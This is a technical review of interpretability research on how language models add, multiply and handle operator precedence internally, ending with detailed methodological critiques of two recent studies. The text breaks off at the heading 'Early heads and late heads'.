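A model could evaluate (4 + 3) × 5 in tree order, computing 7 and then 35, without doing either step the way a pupil would. To add 36 and 59, a pupil adds 6 and 9, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1. The order of operations doesn't prescribe a method of adding, so an unfamiliar method isn't evidence that a model groups expressions differently. But the method does affect what researchers should look for, because an intermediate result may exist inside the model only in pieces.

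### From the operands to the last position

In 2023, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan traced the broad route that information takes through a model during arithmetic in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They asked GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" and replaced the output of one attention block or MLP at a time with its output from a run with different numbers. At the positions of the operands, the first MLP had the largest effect. At the last position, the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 mattered most. Changing the operator instead of the numbers gave a similar pattern.

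To separate the effect of the operands from that of the result, Stolfo and colleagues paired questions that had different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping attention outputs between the paired questions still had much the same effect, but the effect of the MLPs around layer 20 fell sharply. So attention brings the operands to the last position, and the late MLPs at that position produce the result.

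Later work confirmed this route in other models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that only a few attention heads in Llama-3-8B matter for two-number problems, and that each copies information from a single position to the last one. Their probes could read the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. This fits Mamidanna and colleagues' finding that the transfer happens in layers 15 and 16. In GPT-NeoX-20B, Baeumel and colleagues swapped attention outputs and found that layers 12 to 19 bring in the operands and the operator. They saw no such specialisation among layers in GPT-2 XL, which can't do simple arithmetic. The accounts differ mainly on what the MLPs do once the operands arrive.

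### Many partial rules

An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the incoming vector. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A researcher can therefore check which problems activate a neuron and which answers its output makes more likely.

Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations and concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B is strongly active on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first operand, to two equal operands, or to results with a particular remainder when divided by a given number. For 226 − 68, no single one of these neurons picks out 158, but their combined effect gives it the highest score.

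About 200 neurons in each layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to answer correctly. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons matched to one type, accuracy on problems to which that rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. On average, the problems the model got wrong had more neurons whose rules applied than those it got right, but the neurons' combined effect in favour of the correct answer was slightly weaker.

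Nikankin and colleagues defined the types by looking at activation patterns and counted a neuron as a match if its activations overlapped enough with a pattern, so the 91% is less impressive than it sounds. It is good evidence that individual neurons respond to simple numerical properties, but those responses could still be parts of a more systematic method.

### Numbers as angles

Three hours after eleven o'clock, a clock shows two. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add numbers in a similar way, by turning. In their account, the model represents a number a by nine quantities:

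a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of cosine and sine gives a point on a circle, which the numbers go round once every T steps. Combined with the straight line for a itself, the circles form a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59 this gives:

| Period T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it says about the sum |
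|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | it is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | its last two digits are 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough to identify 95 if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. On the circle with period 2, 94 and 96 are opposite 95, which makes them easier to rule out.

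Patching supports this account of how numbers are represented. At some layers, patching in a version of the last position's vector rebuilt from only the nine quantities for a + b restored the right answer better than patching in a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring in the operands' helices, MLPs 14 to 18 build the sum's helix, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

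The evidence that models rotate the helix is weaker. They could do so using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate that calculation in the model. The helix of the sum also had less effect on the answer in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use.

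Feucht and colleagues, who studied questions about months and weekdays, identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that MLP's neurons, that write to the directions representing the sum. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on plain additions from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

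Feucht and colleagues could also change the model's answers about months by setting the angles to those of another sum, but only after enlarging the circles to many times their natural size. Goodfire's summary of this work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, therefore calls the story compelling but incomplete.

### Digit by digit

Levy and Geva propose a representation closer to written numbers, in which each digit has its own circle, so 36 is a 3 on the tens circle and a 6 on the units circle. Their probes recovered every digit of unseen numbers up to 2,000 with an average accuracy of 91% in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. When the probes used other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%, though base 5 reached about 70%.

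To test whether the model uses these digits, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. In 375 + 0, for example, moving the tens digit from 7 to 2 should make Llama answer 325. Llama gave the exact expected answer 10 to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, which is far above the 0.1% expected by chance. It gave a close answer about half the time. The low rate of exact answers suggests that the model also stores the number in some other way, or that some information had already left the position.

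Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for the same division in the calculation. They ranked MLP neurons by how well their activations distinguished one digit's sub-problem from another, such as 7 + 1 in the units place. Then they ran 347 + 231 = 578 with the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons handle only the units, the answer should be 573. In Llama 3 8B, such interventions on additions produced exactly the expected answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The changes in probability were specific to the intended digit, which is good evidence that the models process the digits at least partly separately, though the interventions often failed to change the answer.

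### Two paths for 36 + 59

Anthropic traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million "features", each active on relatively few inputs and often easier to interpret than a neuron. For a single prompt, they could then graph which features increase the activity of which others, and test the graph by changing the features in the original model.

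The graph for 36 + 59 splits the work into parallel paths:

1. One path deals with rough size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. Another deals with the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 lead to a feature for that particular pair, which leads to one for sums ending in 5.
3. The two paths meet. Among the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

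No step in this graph carries a 1, although the model's explanation of its answer includes one. A separate carry is unnecessary because the path that estimates the sum's rough size is enough to choose 95 over 85 for 36 + 59. If the estimate were off by more than 5, the answer would be wrong by exactly 10. Many of Llama's errors on long sums are multiples of 10, so a similar method might explain some of them.

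The Anthropic team also suppressed the features for an operand ending in 6. The model then answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size but added 9 to 9 in the units. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92. The paths can therefore be separated, but a simple rule about digits doesn't predict every answer.

The step that recognises a particular pair of digits resembles a memorised addition table, and it also has a mathematical explanation. In a simple MLP, the input to a neuron is the sum of separate contributions from the two operands. The neuron's inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A neuron that responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. Recognising pairs first, and then grouping those with the same sum, avoids this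 problem.

### What changes for multiplication

There is much less evidence about how models multiply. A table of digit pairs would also work for multiplication, since 6 × 9 always contributes a final 4. Rotation on the same circles would not, because turning by the angles for 3 and 5 gives 8, not 15. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tested multiplication by 1.5, the helix still carried useful information, but a general summary with the same number of dimensions did better, whereas the helix had done better for addition. GPT-J may therefore use some other structure for products.

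Nikankin and colleagues also found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the other three. A model that evaluates 4 + 3 × 5 therefore needs partly different neurons for the addition and the multiplication, even if both rely on rules of the same kind.

Small models may also fail at a multiplication in one notation that they can do in another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama models the same 2,520 products as symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama-3-8B got 75.4% right in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in word problems. Llama-3.2-1B got 21.0% right in symbols and 73.3% in code. A model that gets (4 + 3) × 5 wrong could therefore have grouped the terms correctly and failed at the multiplication because of the notation.

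### A sum inside a longer expression

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case with two operations, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continued the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, as they would in a simple addition. But combined with features indicating that a multiplication was still to come, they also activated later features that use 9 as an intermediate step.

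This is direct, if limited, evidence that the mechanism for one addition can supply a step of a longer calculation. Lindsey and colleagues say the graph suggests a general strategy. A stronger test would replace the features for 4 + 5 with those for 4 + 6 and check whether the answer changes to 30. Drawing any conclusion about precedence would also require the matching trace for 4 + 5 * 3.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are cases where the method worked.

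### The same machinery in other tasks

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active even in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The same feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict when an observation ends.

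Llama shows similar reuse. Naganna and colleagues identified the most important late neurons for each of their three formats and kept those shared by all three. They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions. For multiplication it corrected 80 to 85%, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

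Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from how the model activates it. The first claim fits their evidence well, but the second is less certain. Late neurons in a successful run may already hold the finished answer, and copying that answer would correct a mistake whatever caused it. The shared neurons help explain why Mamidanna and colleagues' circuit worked on plain sums but failed on code and word problems. The model may bring the numbers to the last position by a different route in each format, then combine them using many of the same components.

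In *Assign and Add*, a very small model that learned modular addition also used the same circuit whether the numbers were in the prompt or it first had to look up the values of variables. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses circuit sharing to predict which individual problems a model will solve in a new format.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a circuit for parsing arithmetic does poorly at solving it, and that a circuit for solving arithmetic does poorly at parsing it. If this holds more widely, a model may use different components to work out how an expression is grouped than it uses to add and multiply. Finding the neurons that do addition would then teach a researcher little about how the model handles precedence.

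### Small models that learn to carry

The clearest examples of carrying come from small transformers trained only on arithmetic. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer model that handles the digit positions in parallel and fails in one rare case. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, explain the failure with the example 555 + 446. The model answers 901 instead of 1001 because it carries from the units to the tens but not from the tens to the hundreds.

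Carries of this kind are hard for a model that writes its answer from left to right, since it has to settle every carry before it writes the first digit. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models with a few layers each, using plenty of examples with long chains of carries. The accurate ones give each pair of digits one of three labels:

- 1 if the pair adds up to 10 or more, so it always produces a carry
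- 0 if it adds up to 8 or less, so it never does
- U if it adds up to 9, so it produces a carry only if it receives one

A U then takes the value of the pair to its right. In 46 + 59, the tens digits add up to 9 and get a U. The units digits add up to 15 and get a 1, so the U becomes a 1, and the answer, 105, has a 1 in the hundreds place. In 36 + 59, the tens digits add up to 8, so there is no carry into the hundreds whatever the units digits are.

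Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million problems, and all 27 of those that could add contained the components this method requires. When Quirke and colleagues replaced all but 48 of the 152 components in one five-digit model with averages, the model kept 94% of its accuracy on additions. With 48 random components instead, it got nothing right. In a few models, they also changed only the carry that decided a digit, and this changed exactly the digits of the answer that depended on it. The evidence is weaker for subtraction. In a six-digit model, keeping only the components they had identified preserved about half the accuracy or less.

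Small models can split up addition in different ways. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) studied two-layer models in which the first layer mostly adds the digits, attention in the second layer determines where a carry is needed, and the final MLP applies it. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) splits addition into similar parts but derives each digit of the answer from only three pairs of digits, which isn't enough when a carry passes through several nines.

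These results show that a transformer can learn exact addition, but they are weak evidence that general language models do so. Kruthoff found only suggestive signs of the same method in three 7-billion-parameter language models, and Quirke and colleagues contrast their own small models with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those small models read and write one digit at a time and train on many sums with difficult carries. A general model learns from ordinary text, where such sums are presumably rare, and may write a whole three-digit answer as one token.

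### Can all the accounts hold?

These accounts are largely compatible because they often describe the same thing at different levels. For example, a neuron might be active whenever a sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a partial rule, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would see it as part of the circle with period 10. It would also fit a circuit for the units digit, or Anthropic's path for the last digit. Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons illustrate this, since each has a simple periodic pattern and together they produce the angles of the sum.

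The accounts conflict over carries. If a model computed each digit of 36 + 59 independently, it would get 85, so the tens digit has to depend on the units. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an estimate of the sum's rough size accounts for the carry. Baeumel and colleagues left carries out of their main tests of separate digit circuits, but concluded from a further experiment on Llama 3 8B that sums with carries use the same mechanisms.

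The estimates of how many neurons take part also measure different things, so they can differ without conflicting. Feucht and colleagues counted 28 neurons in one layer that write to the sum, and Nikankin and colleagues counted about 200 per layer that are enough for a correct answer. The digit circuits in *Modular Arithmetic* include about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B, but neurons qualified because their activity distinguished digit problems, whether or not they were needed for the answer.

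It is less clear whether these mechanisms amount to an algorithm. Adding angles is exact in principle, and a model could carry it out imprecisely with neurons that each look like a rule of thumb. But nobody has isolated the exact step that combines the operands' angles. The main studies also looked at different models, so a single model may not use every mechanism described here.

When an expression has more than one operation, it matters whether a model combines the pieces of the first result before the next step. In (36 + 59) × 3, it could in theory keep "near 92" and "ends in 5" separate and multiply each by 3. The closest number to 276 that ends in 5 is 275, but the correct answer is 285. Multiplying increases the error in the rough size, so a model that reliably solves such expressions probably needs a more precise intermediate result than these two pieces. That result may still be stored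 as several angles, in which case a lens that checks for the token 95 could miss it.

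## A test of operator precedence in Llama 3.2 3B

In October 2025, Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues applied several of these tools to one small model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, and added ablations in a revision that November. They conclude that the model computes intermediate results and that attention in its first layer encodes precedence in each operator's vector. Their evidence is fairly good for the first conclusion but weak for the second.

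According to a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, and each of its residual-stream vectors contains 3,072 numbers. The layers are numbered from 0 to 27.

### The six forms

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues used operands from 1 to 9 and paired + or − with × or ÷. They arranged each pair of operators in six ways. The table shows these arrangements with + and ×. Its last column gives the number of prompts of each form across all the operator pairs.

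| Example | Expected intermediate result | First result from left to right | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4 + 3) × 5 | 7 | 7 | 1,521 |
| 4 + (3 × 5) | 15 | 7 | 1,197 |
| (4 × 3) + 5 | 12 | 12 | 1,657 |
| 4 × (3 + 5) | 8 | 12 | 1,318 |
| 4 + 3 × 5 | 15 | 7 | 1,197 |
| 4 × 3 + 5 | 12 | 12 | 1,657 |

The model answered 4,401 of the 8,547 prompts correctly. All later measurements of intermediate results use only those 4,401 prompts, which brings the risks of filtering for correct answers.

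The written description of the prompts contains two slips. It gives the forms with brackets on the right the same formulas as those with brackets on the left. It also restricts every value to positive whole numbers, which would leave only 8,120 prompts. Allowing zero, as in (4 − 4) × 5, and placing the brackets as the forms' names imply gives exactly 8,547, so readers can still reconstruct the full set and check what the results could mean.

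### Counting intermediate results with the lens

For each correctly answered prompt, Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and looked for the expected intermediate result, written either in digits or as a word such as "eleven". This result became the top token for 2,799 prompts (63.6%), in layers 16 to 27, with a peak around layers 18 and 19. The lens suits these prompts well because no value exceeds 162, so each is a single token.

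The paper is not entirely clear about what counted as a detection. The method section describes a search through the top ten tokens, while the results section reports 2,799 cases in which the intermediate result was the top token, which is a much stricter criterion.

If only top tokens counted as detections, the detections in layer 27 need explaining. Layer 27 is the last layer, where the lens shows the model's own prediction, which for these prompts is always the correct answer. An intermediate result can be the top token there only if it equals the final answer, as in (4 + 3) × 1. This is true of 670 of the 8,547 prompts, and each one that the model answers correctly would automatically count as a detection.

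The finding would hold without these 670 prompts. Even if the model got all of them right, the expected result would still have reached the top for 2,129 of the other 3,731 prompts, or 57%. There is no reason to expect a model that mapped the operands directly to the answer to produce these results so often.

The count is much less informative about which procedure the model follows, because Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues did not also count the rival intermediate result. For 2 + 3 × 3, one of the published examples, they looked for the 9 but not for the 5 that a left-to-right procedure would compute first. If the 5 reached the top as often as the 9, the model might be adding and multiplying whatever numbers are next to each other.

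In three of the six forms, the operation on the left comes first under both tree order and left-to-right order, so even counting both numbers couldn't distinguish the two orders. These forms make up 4,835 of the prompts, so all 2,799 detections could in principle have come from them. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues illustrate one of these forms layer by layer with (8 + 4) × 2. The lens shows 12 before the final answer, 24, as it would under either order. Finding an 8 wouldn't have shown that the model multiplied first, because 8 is the first operand as well as the product of 4 and 2.

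They also found that, in the layer where the intermediate result first appeared, the MLP brought it to the top in every case. This fits the division of labour that Baeumel and colleagues found between attention and MLPs. It also makes it less likely that the lens was mostly picking up operands that attention had copied from the prompt, as could happen with (8 ÷ 1) + 5, where the intermediate result, 8, is already in the prompt.

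A linear probe trained to predict the intermediate result scored highly from just after layer 0. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues read this as a sign that the model encodes the result from there on, although they conclude that the encoding is clearest in the deeper layers. The early scores probably come from the probe itself, since a linear probe can do much of this arithmetic from the stored operands. If layer 0 had computed the result, it would be odd for the lens to show no sign of it until layer 16. Training the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights would test this explanation.

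### Removing attention from layer 0

When Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues removed attention from layer 0, 95.7% of the answers became wrong. We'd expect this if that attention gave the operators their precedence, but there are many other possible reasons for it.

The first attention layer matters for nearly everything a transformer does. *First Attentions Last* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2025) removed attention from one layer of GPT-2 at a time and measured how well the model still predicted ordinary text. Removing it from the first layer did far more damage than removing it from any later one. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) bypassed whole layers and found that transformers depend most on the early ones. In Qwen3-8B, bypassing layer 0 caused a sharp spike in loss.

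Some researchers avoid the problem by not ablating the earliest layers. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) did this in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, a study of how Llama-3.2-3B and two other models distinguish the meanings of words such as "bank". They wanted to measure the effect on the computation, not a general disruption of the information entering it.

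The size of the drop is a reason for doubt. If the ablation had removed only the grouping, so that the model worked from left to right, it would still get (4 + 3) × 5, (4 × 3) + 5 and 4 × 3 + 5 right. At most 3,712 of the 4,401 correctly answered prompts can have one of the other three forms, so working from left to right could make at most 84% of the 4,401 answers wrong. The drop was larger than that, so the ablation must have damaged something besides precedence, perhaps the model's ability to tell which numbers it was given.

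Two easy checks would help. One is to run the same ablation on plain sums such as 4 + 3, where precedence doesn't matter. The other is to sort the wrong answers by type. If the model now answers 35 to 4 + 3 × 5 and still answers 17 to 4 × 3 + 5, the ablation has affected precedence. If it answers with unrelated numbers or with words, the ablation has damaged the model more generally.

### The probe with a perfect score

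Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the vectors at the operators in layer 0 to predict whether each operator comes first or second in the calculation. They took the vectors from before and after attention, used only correctly answered prompts, and held out 20% of the data for testing. The classifier was 100% accurate, which they consider strong evidence that the model represents precedence.

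With all six forms in the data, a perfect score should be impossible. The multiplication is done first in 2 × 3 + 4 and second in 2 × (3 + 4), but both begin with "2 ×", so the vector at the × is the same. Any probe must therefore give the same answer for both and get one wrong.

This limits the score a probe can reach. The 8,547 prompts contain 17,094 operators. At best, a probe would get every first operator right in prompts like 2 × 3 + 4 and make one error in each of the 1,318 prompts like 2 × (3 + 4), for an accuracy of 92.3%. Keeping only the correctly answered prompts changes the figure, but the conflict remains if both prompts in any such pair are kept. Some of the pairs are as easy as 1 × 2 + 3 and 1 × (2 + 3), so at least a few probably were.

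Several explanations are possible:

- **Merged tokens.** If the prompts had no spaces, the tokenizer might have fused × and the opening bracket into one token, which would give the answer away. The published examples do have spaces around the operators, which makes this less likely. Digits can't be involved, since *IGC* reports that the number tokens of Llama 3.1 never contain other characters, and Llama 3.2 presumably splits text the same way.
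- **A restricted set of prompts.** To illustrate the probe's task, Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues contrast (2 + 3) × 4 with (2 × 3) + 4. In both, the first operator in the text also comes first in the calculation. A probe trained on these two forms could get everything right from an operator's position. With all four bracketed forms, it would only need to detect whether the operator is inside the brackets.
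- **An indexing slip.** If the code read the vector one position too late, it would get the bracket in one prompt and the 3 in the other, and could easily tell them apart.

The restricted set seems the most likely of these, but a list of the prompts and their tokens would settle the matter.

The held-out data was also a weaker test than it appears. Just after the attention in layer 0, the vector at the first operator depends only on the operator, the number before it and whether there is an opening bracket. With four operators and nine numbers, there are at most 4 × 9 × 2 = 72 different vectors. Thousands of prompts share them, so a random split puts copies of practically every test vector in the training data. Because the vectors have 3,072 dimensions, a linear classifier could also probably learn arbitrary labels for 72 of them just as well.

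The study's visual evidence has similar limits. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues plotted the operators' vectors before and after the attention in layer 0 using UMAP, a method that places similar vectors close together on a flat map. After attention, the operators formed clusters by position and precedence. But before attention, the vector at a × depends only on the token, so it is the same in every prompt. Attention adds information about the preceding text, and almost any such information would spread the points out.

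A simpler explanation is that the early vectors reflect the layout of the expression. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found that early layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct encode the positions of operands and operators when the model adds numbers, a task that doesn't involve precedence. A model needs the layout to work out the grouping, but it can encode the layout without having worked out which operation comes first.

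### Partial embedding swap

The study's most original technique is partial embedding swap, which exchanges some of the numbers in the vector at one operator with those in the vector at the other. The aim is to find the dimensions that encode precedence, a dimension being one fixed place in the list of 3,072 numbers. On 3 + 4 × 5, whose correct answer is 23, the procedure looks for a swap that makes the model answer 35, the left-to-right result:

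1. Run the model normally and record the score of the token 35.
2. In layer 0, exchange the first number in the vector at the + with the first number in the vector at the ×. Let the remaining layers run and record how much the score of 35 rises.
3. Undo the exchange and repeat this for every other dimension.
4. Rank the dimensions by how much each one raised the score.
5. Exchange the best dimension, then the best two together, then the best three, and so on, until 35 becomes the top token or the list runs out.

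In symbols, if p and q are the vectors at the two operators, exchanging dimension i gives

p′ᵢ = qᵢ and q′ᵢ = pᵢ

and its contribution is

Cᵢ = score of 35 after the exchange − score of 35 before it

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues report that this changed the model's top answer in multiple instances, and give examples. The examples don't establish a success rate over all the prompts.

The printed pseudocode also reverses the target. It defines the target as the answer that respects precedence, which would be 23 here, but the main text describes a search for 35. A search for 23 would have nothing to change when the model already answers the prompt correctly. This is probably a labelling error, but anyone repeating the experiment will have to guess which target was used.

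A more serious problem is that the search selects dimensions because they raise the score of 35. It tries all 3,072, keeps the ones that raise it most and combines them until the answer changes. A search like this might well make the model answer 29, which no sensible reading of 3 + 4 × 5 produces, but that would not show that the model has dimensions for 29.

The missing control is to run the same search with an arbitrary target that starts with about the same score as 35, since a number that already scores fairly high is easier to reach. If 35 takes ten dimensions and comparable numbers take several hundred or can't be reached at all, the search has found something specific to 35. If they all take about the same number of dimensions, the swap shows only that the answer depends on the vectors at the operators.

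For comparison, exchanging every dimension should give 17. Before the attention in layer 0, the two vectors encode only which operator is which, so a complete exchange is the same as typing 3 × 4 + 5. Getting 35 requires keeping both operations but doing the addition first. A partial exchange might achieve that by moving a code for precedence and leaving the operations unchanged. It might also create two hybrid operators, unlike anything in the model's training, that happen to make 35 more likely.

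*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how intervening on selected directions can mislead in this way. One direction may vary with the property of interest without affecting the output, while another may normally stay almost constant but strongly affect the output when set to an unusual value. Swapping a combination of the two changes the answer as predicted, even though the model normally uses neither to carry that property. The individual dimensions selected in a partial embedding swap could be of the second kind.

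If the exchange comes after the attention in layer 0, the vector at the × can already contain information about all of "3 + 4 ×". The exchange then moves information about the "4 ×" to the +, which comes too early in the prompt to have it otherwise, so the later layers work from a vector that no prompt could produce.

### Which reruns would settle the rest

The lens results show that this small model often produces the expected intermediate result within a single forward pass, and that the MLPs bring it to the top of the lens ranking. They don't show that precedence determines which operation the model performs first. The layer 0 experiments show that the operators' vectors reflect the text before them and that the answer depends on those vectors, but both would also be true of a model that ignored precedence.

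Most of the open questions need only the same model and prompts:

| Measurement | Rerun | Result that would support precedence |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | count both 7 and 15 in 4 + 3 × 5 and in (4 + 3) × 5 | 15 is more frequent in the first, 7 in the second |
| Attention ablation | include 4 + 3 and sort the wrong answers | plain sums survive and errors match the left-to-right value |
| Precedence probe | train on + and ×, then test on − and ÷ | the probe still works on the new operators |
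| Partial embedding swap | fix the dimensions on some prompts, then apply them to others | new prompts also give their left-to-right values |

Bracketed expressions provide another control for the swap, because brackets set the order of operations regardless of precedence. If the selected dimensions encode only precedence, swapping them should change the answer to 3 + 4 × 5 from 23 to 35 but leave the answer to 3 + (4 × 5) at 23. If both answers become 35, the swap has changed something besides precedence.

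None of these reruns would show whether the model uses the intermediate result that the lens detects. To test this, a researcher would have to change only that result at the last token. Layers 18 and 19 are the obvious place to start because detections peak there.

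## A test of mixed expressions in four models

In July 2025, Li and colleagues asked whether models evaluate expressions with several operators in PEMDAS order. They also asked whether a model that answers without written steps is remembering or reasoning, and concluded that neither word fits. In their account, the model parses the whole expression, gathers the numbers at the last token position and computes the answer there. They add that for some expressions the final result depends on an intermediate result.

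Their main model is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers. The other three are Phi-4, Gemma-2-9B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama (listed as Llama 3 in the main text and Llama 3.1 in the appendix). They searched for important components in all four models but read intermediate results only in Qwen and Gemma. They ran the interventions only in Qwen, so most of the conclusions rest on that model.

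### Thirty-two forms, all with brackets

Three numbers and two operators give 32 forms, because each operator can be any of the four and the brackets can go on the left or the right. Li and colleagues made 2,000 examples of each form and kept every operand, intermediate result and answer between 0 and 999. They told the model to reply with the value alone, and padded shorter numbers with zeros, as in "(523 - 054) + 172 =", where the answer is 641.

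The set contains (4 + 3) × 5 and 4 + (3 × 5) but not 4 + 3 × 5, so a model could get every item right by following the brackets, without applying the rule that multiplication comes before addition. The study therefore tests at most whether models follow brackets.

### Scoring every connection

To find the components that matter, a researcher could patch one connection at a time, where a connection runs from the output of one head or MLP to the input of a later one. But even GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, estimate all the effects together with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Like patching, it compares a run on the original prompt, such as (4 + 3) × 5 =, with a run on a changed one, such as (6 + 2) × 9 =. In words, the formula is

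score of a connection = change in the sender's output between the two runs × average sensitivity of the model's prediction to the receiver's input

The sensitivity is a gradient, which measures how much the prediction would shift if the receiver's input changed very slightly. Li and colleagues measure the shift as the distance between the model's new probabilities and its original ones. That distance is at its minimum, zero, at the original prompt, so its gradient there is also zero, and using that gradient alone would give every connection a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this by blending the two prompts' input vectors in several proportions and averaging the gradients. Hanna and colleagues used five blends.

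Li and colleagues scored the connections separately at each token position and separated the inputs that determine which positions an attention head attends to from those that determine what information it moves. With only the top 1% of connections, the model kept 85% of its performance on average. This is a good result, since Hanna and colleagues had aimed for circuits of about that size and quality.

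Like patching, the scores don't detect responses to parts that are the same in both prompts. Li and colleagues replaced numbers or operators but kept the brackets in place, so a component that responds only to the brackets scores zero.

The list of top connections may also depend on the sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran this kind of search on resampled data for three language tasks, using GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. The circuits from different samples had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a more stable variant of the method. Li and colleagues didn't report such a check. Their general findings about which layers matter looked similar in all four models, and are safer to rely on than any list of individual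 heads.

### From the numbers to the last position

At the positions of the three numbers, only the MLPs in about the first 30 layers of Qwen affect the answer. At the last position, the MLPs in layers 31 to 37 push towards the correct answer, while those in layers 41 to 44 push away from it.

To find out what these layers hold, Li and colleagues used Patchscopes, which inserts a saved vector into a second prompt, in this case an expression made of zeros, such as 0 + (0 − 0) =. The numbers became gradually harder to read at their own positions from about layer 15, and rapidly harder from about layer 30. Intermediate and final results began to appear at the last position around layer 31.

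This resembles the route in Llama, where Mamidanna and colleagues found that two layers of transfer to the last position were enough for sums. Polyakov and colleagues found that in three-number problems, the numbers reach the final equals sign at layers 14 to 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The transfer happens somewhat later in Qwen, relative to its depth.

With Patchscopes, the layers after the insertion may have done some of the arithmetic. For 3 + (6 − 2) =, they could subtract the 2 from the 6, add the 0 at the start of the second prompt and output 4. Li and colleagues saw the same trends with the logit lens, which avoids this problem.

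Qwen splits numbers into digits, so the next token can contain only the first digit of an intermediate result such as 469. Li and colleagues don't say whether they counted a matching first digit as a match or let the model write all three digits. First-digit matches would often happen by chance and couldn't distinguish 469 from 432. The same doubt applies to the readings in Gemma.

### Early heads and late heads

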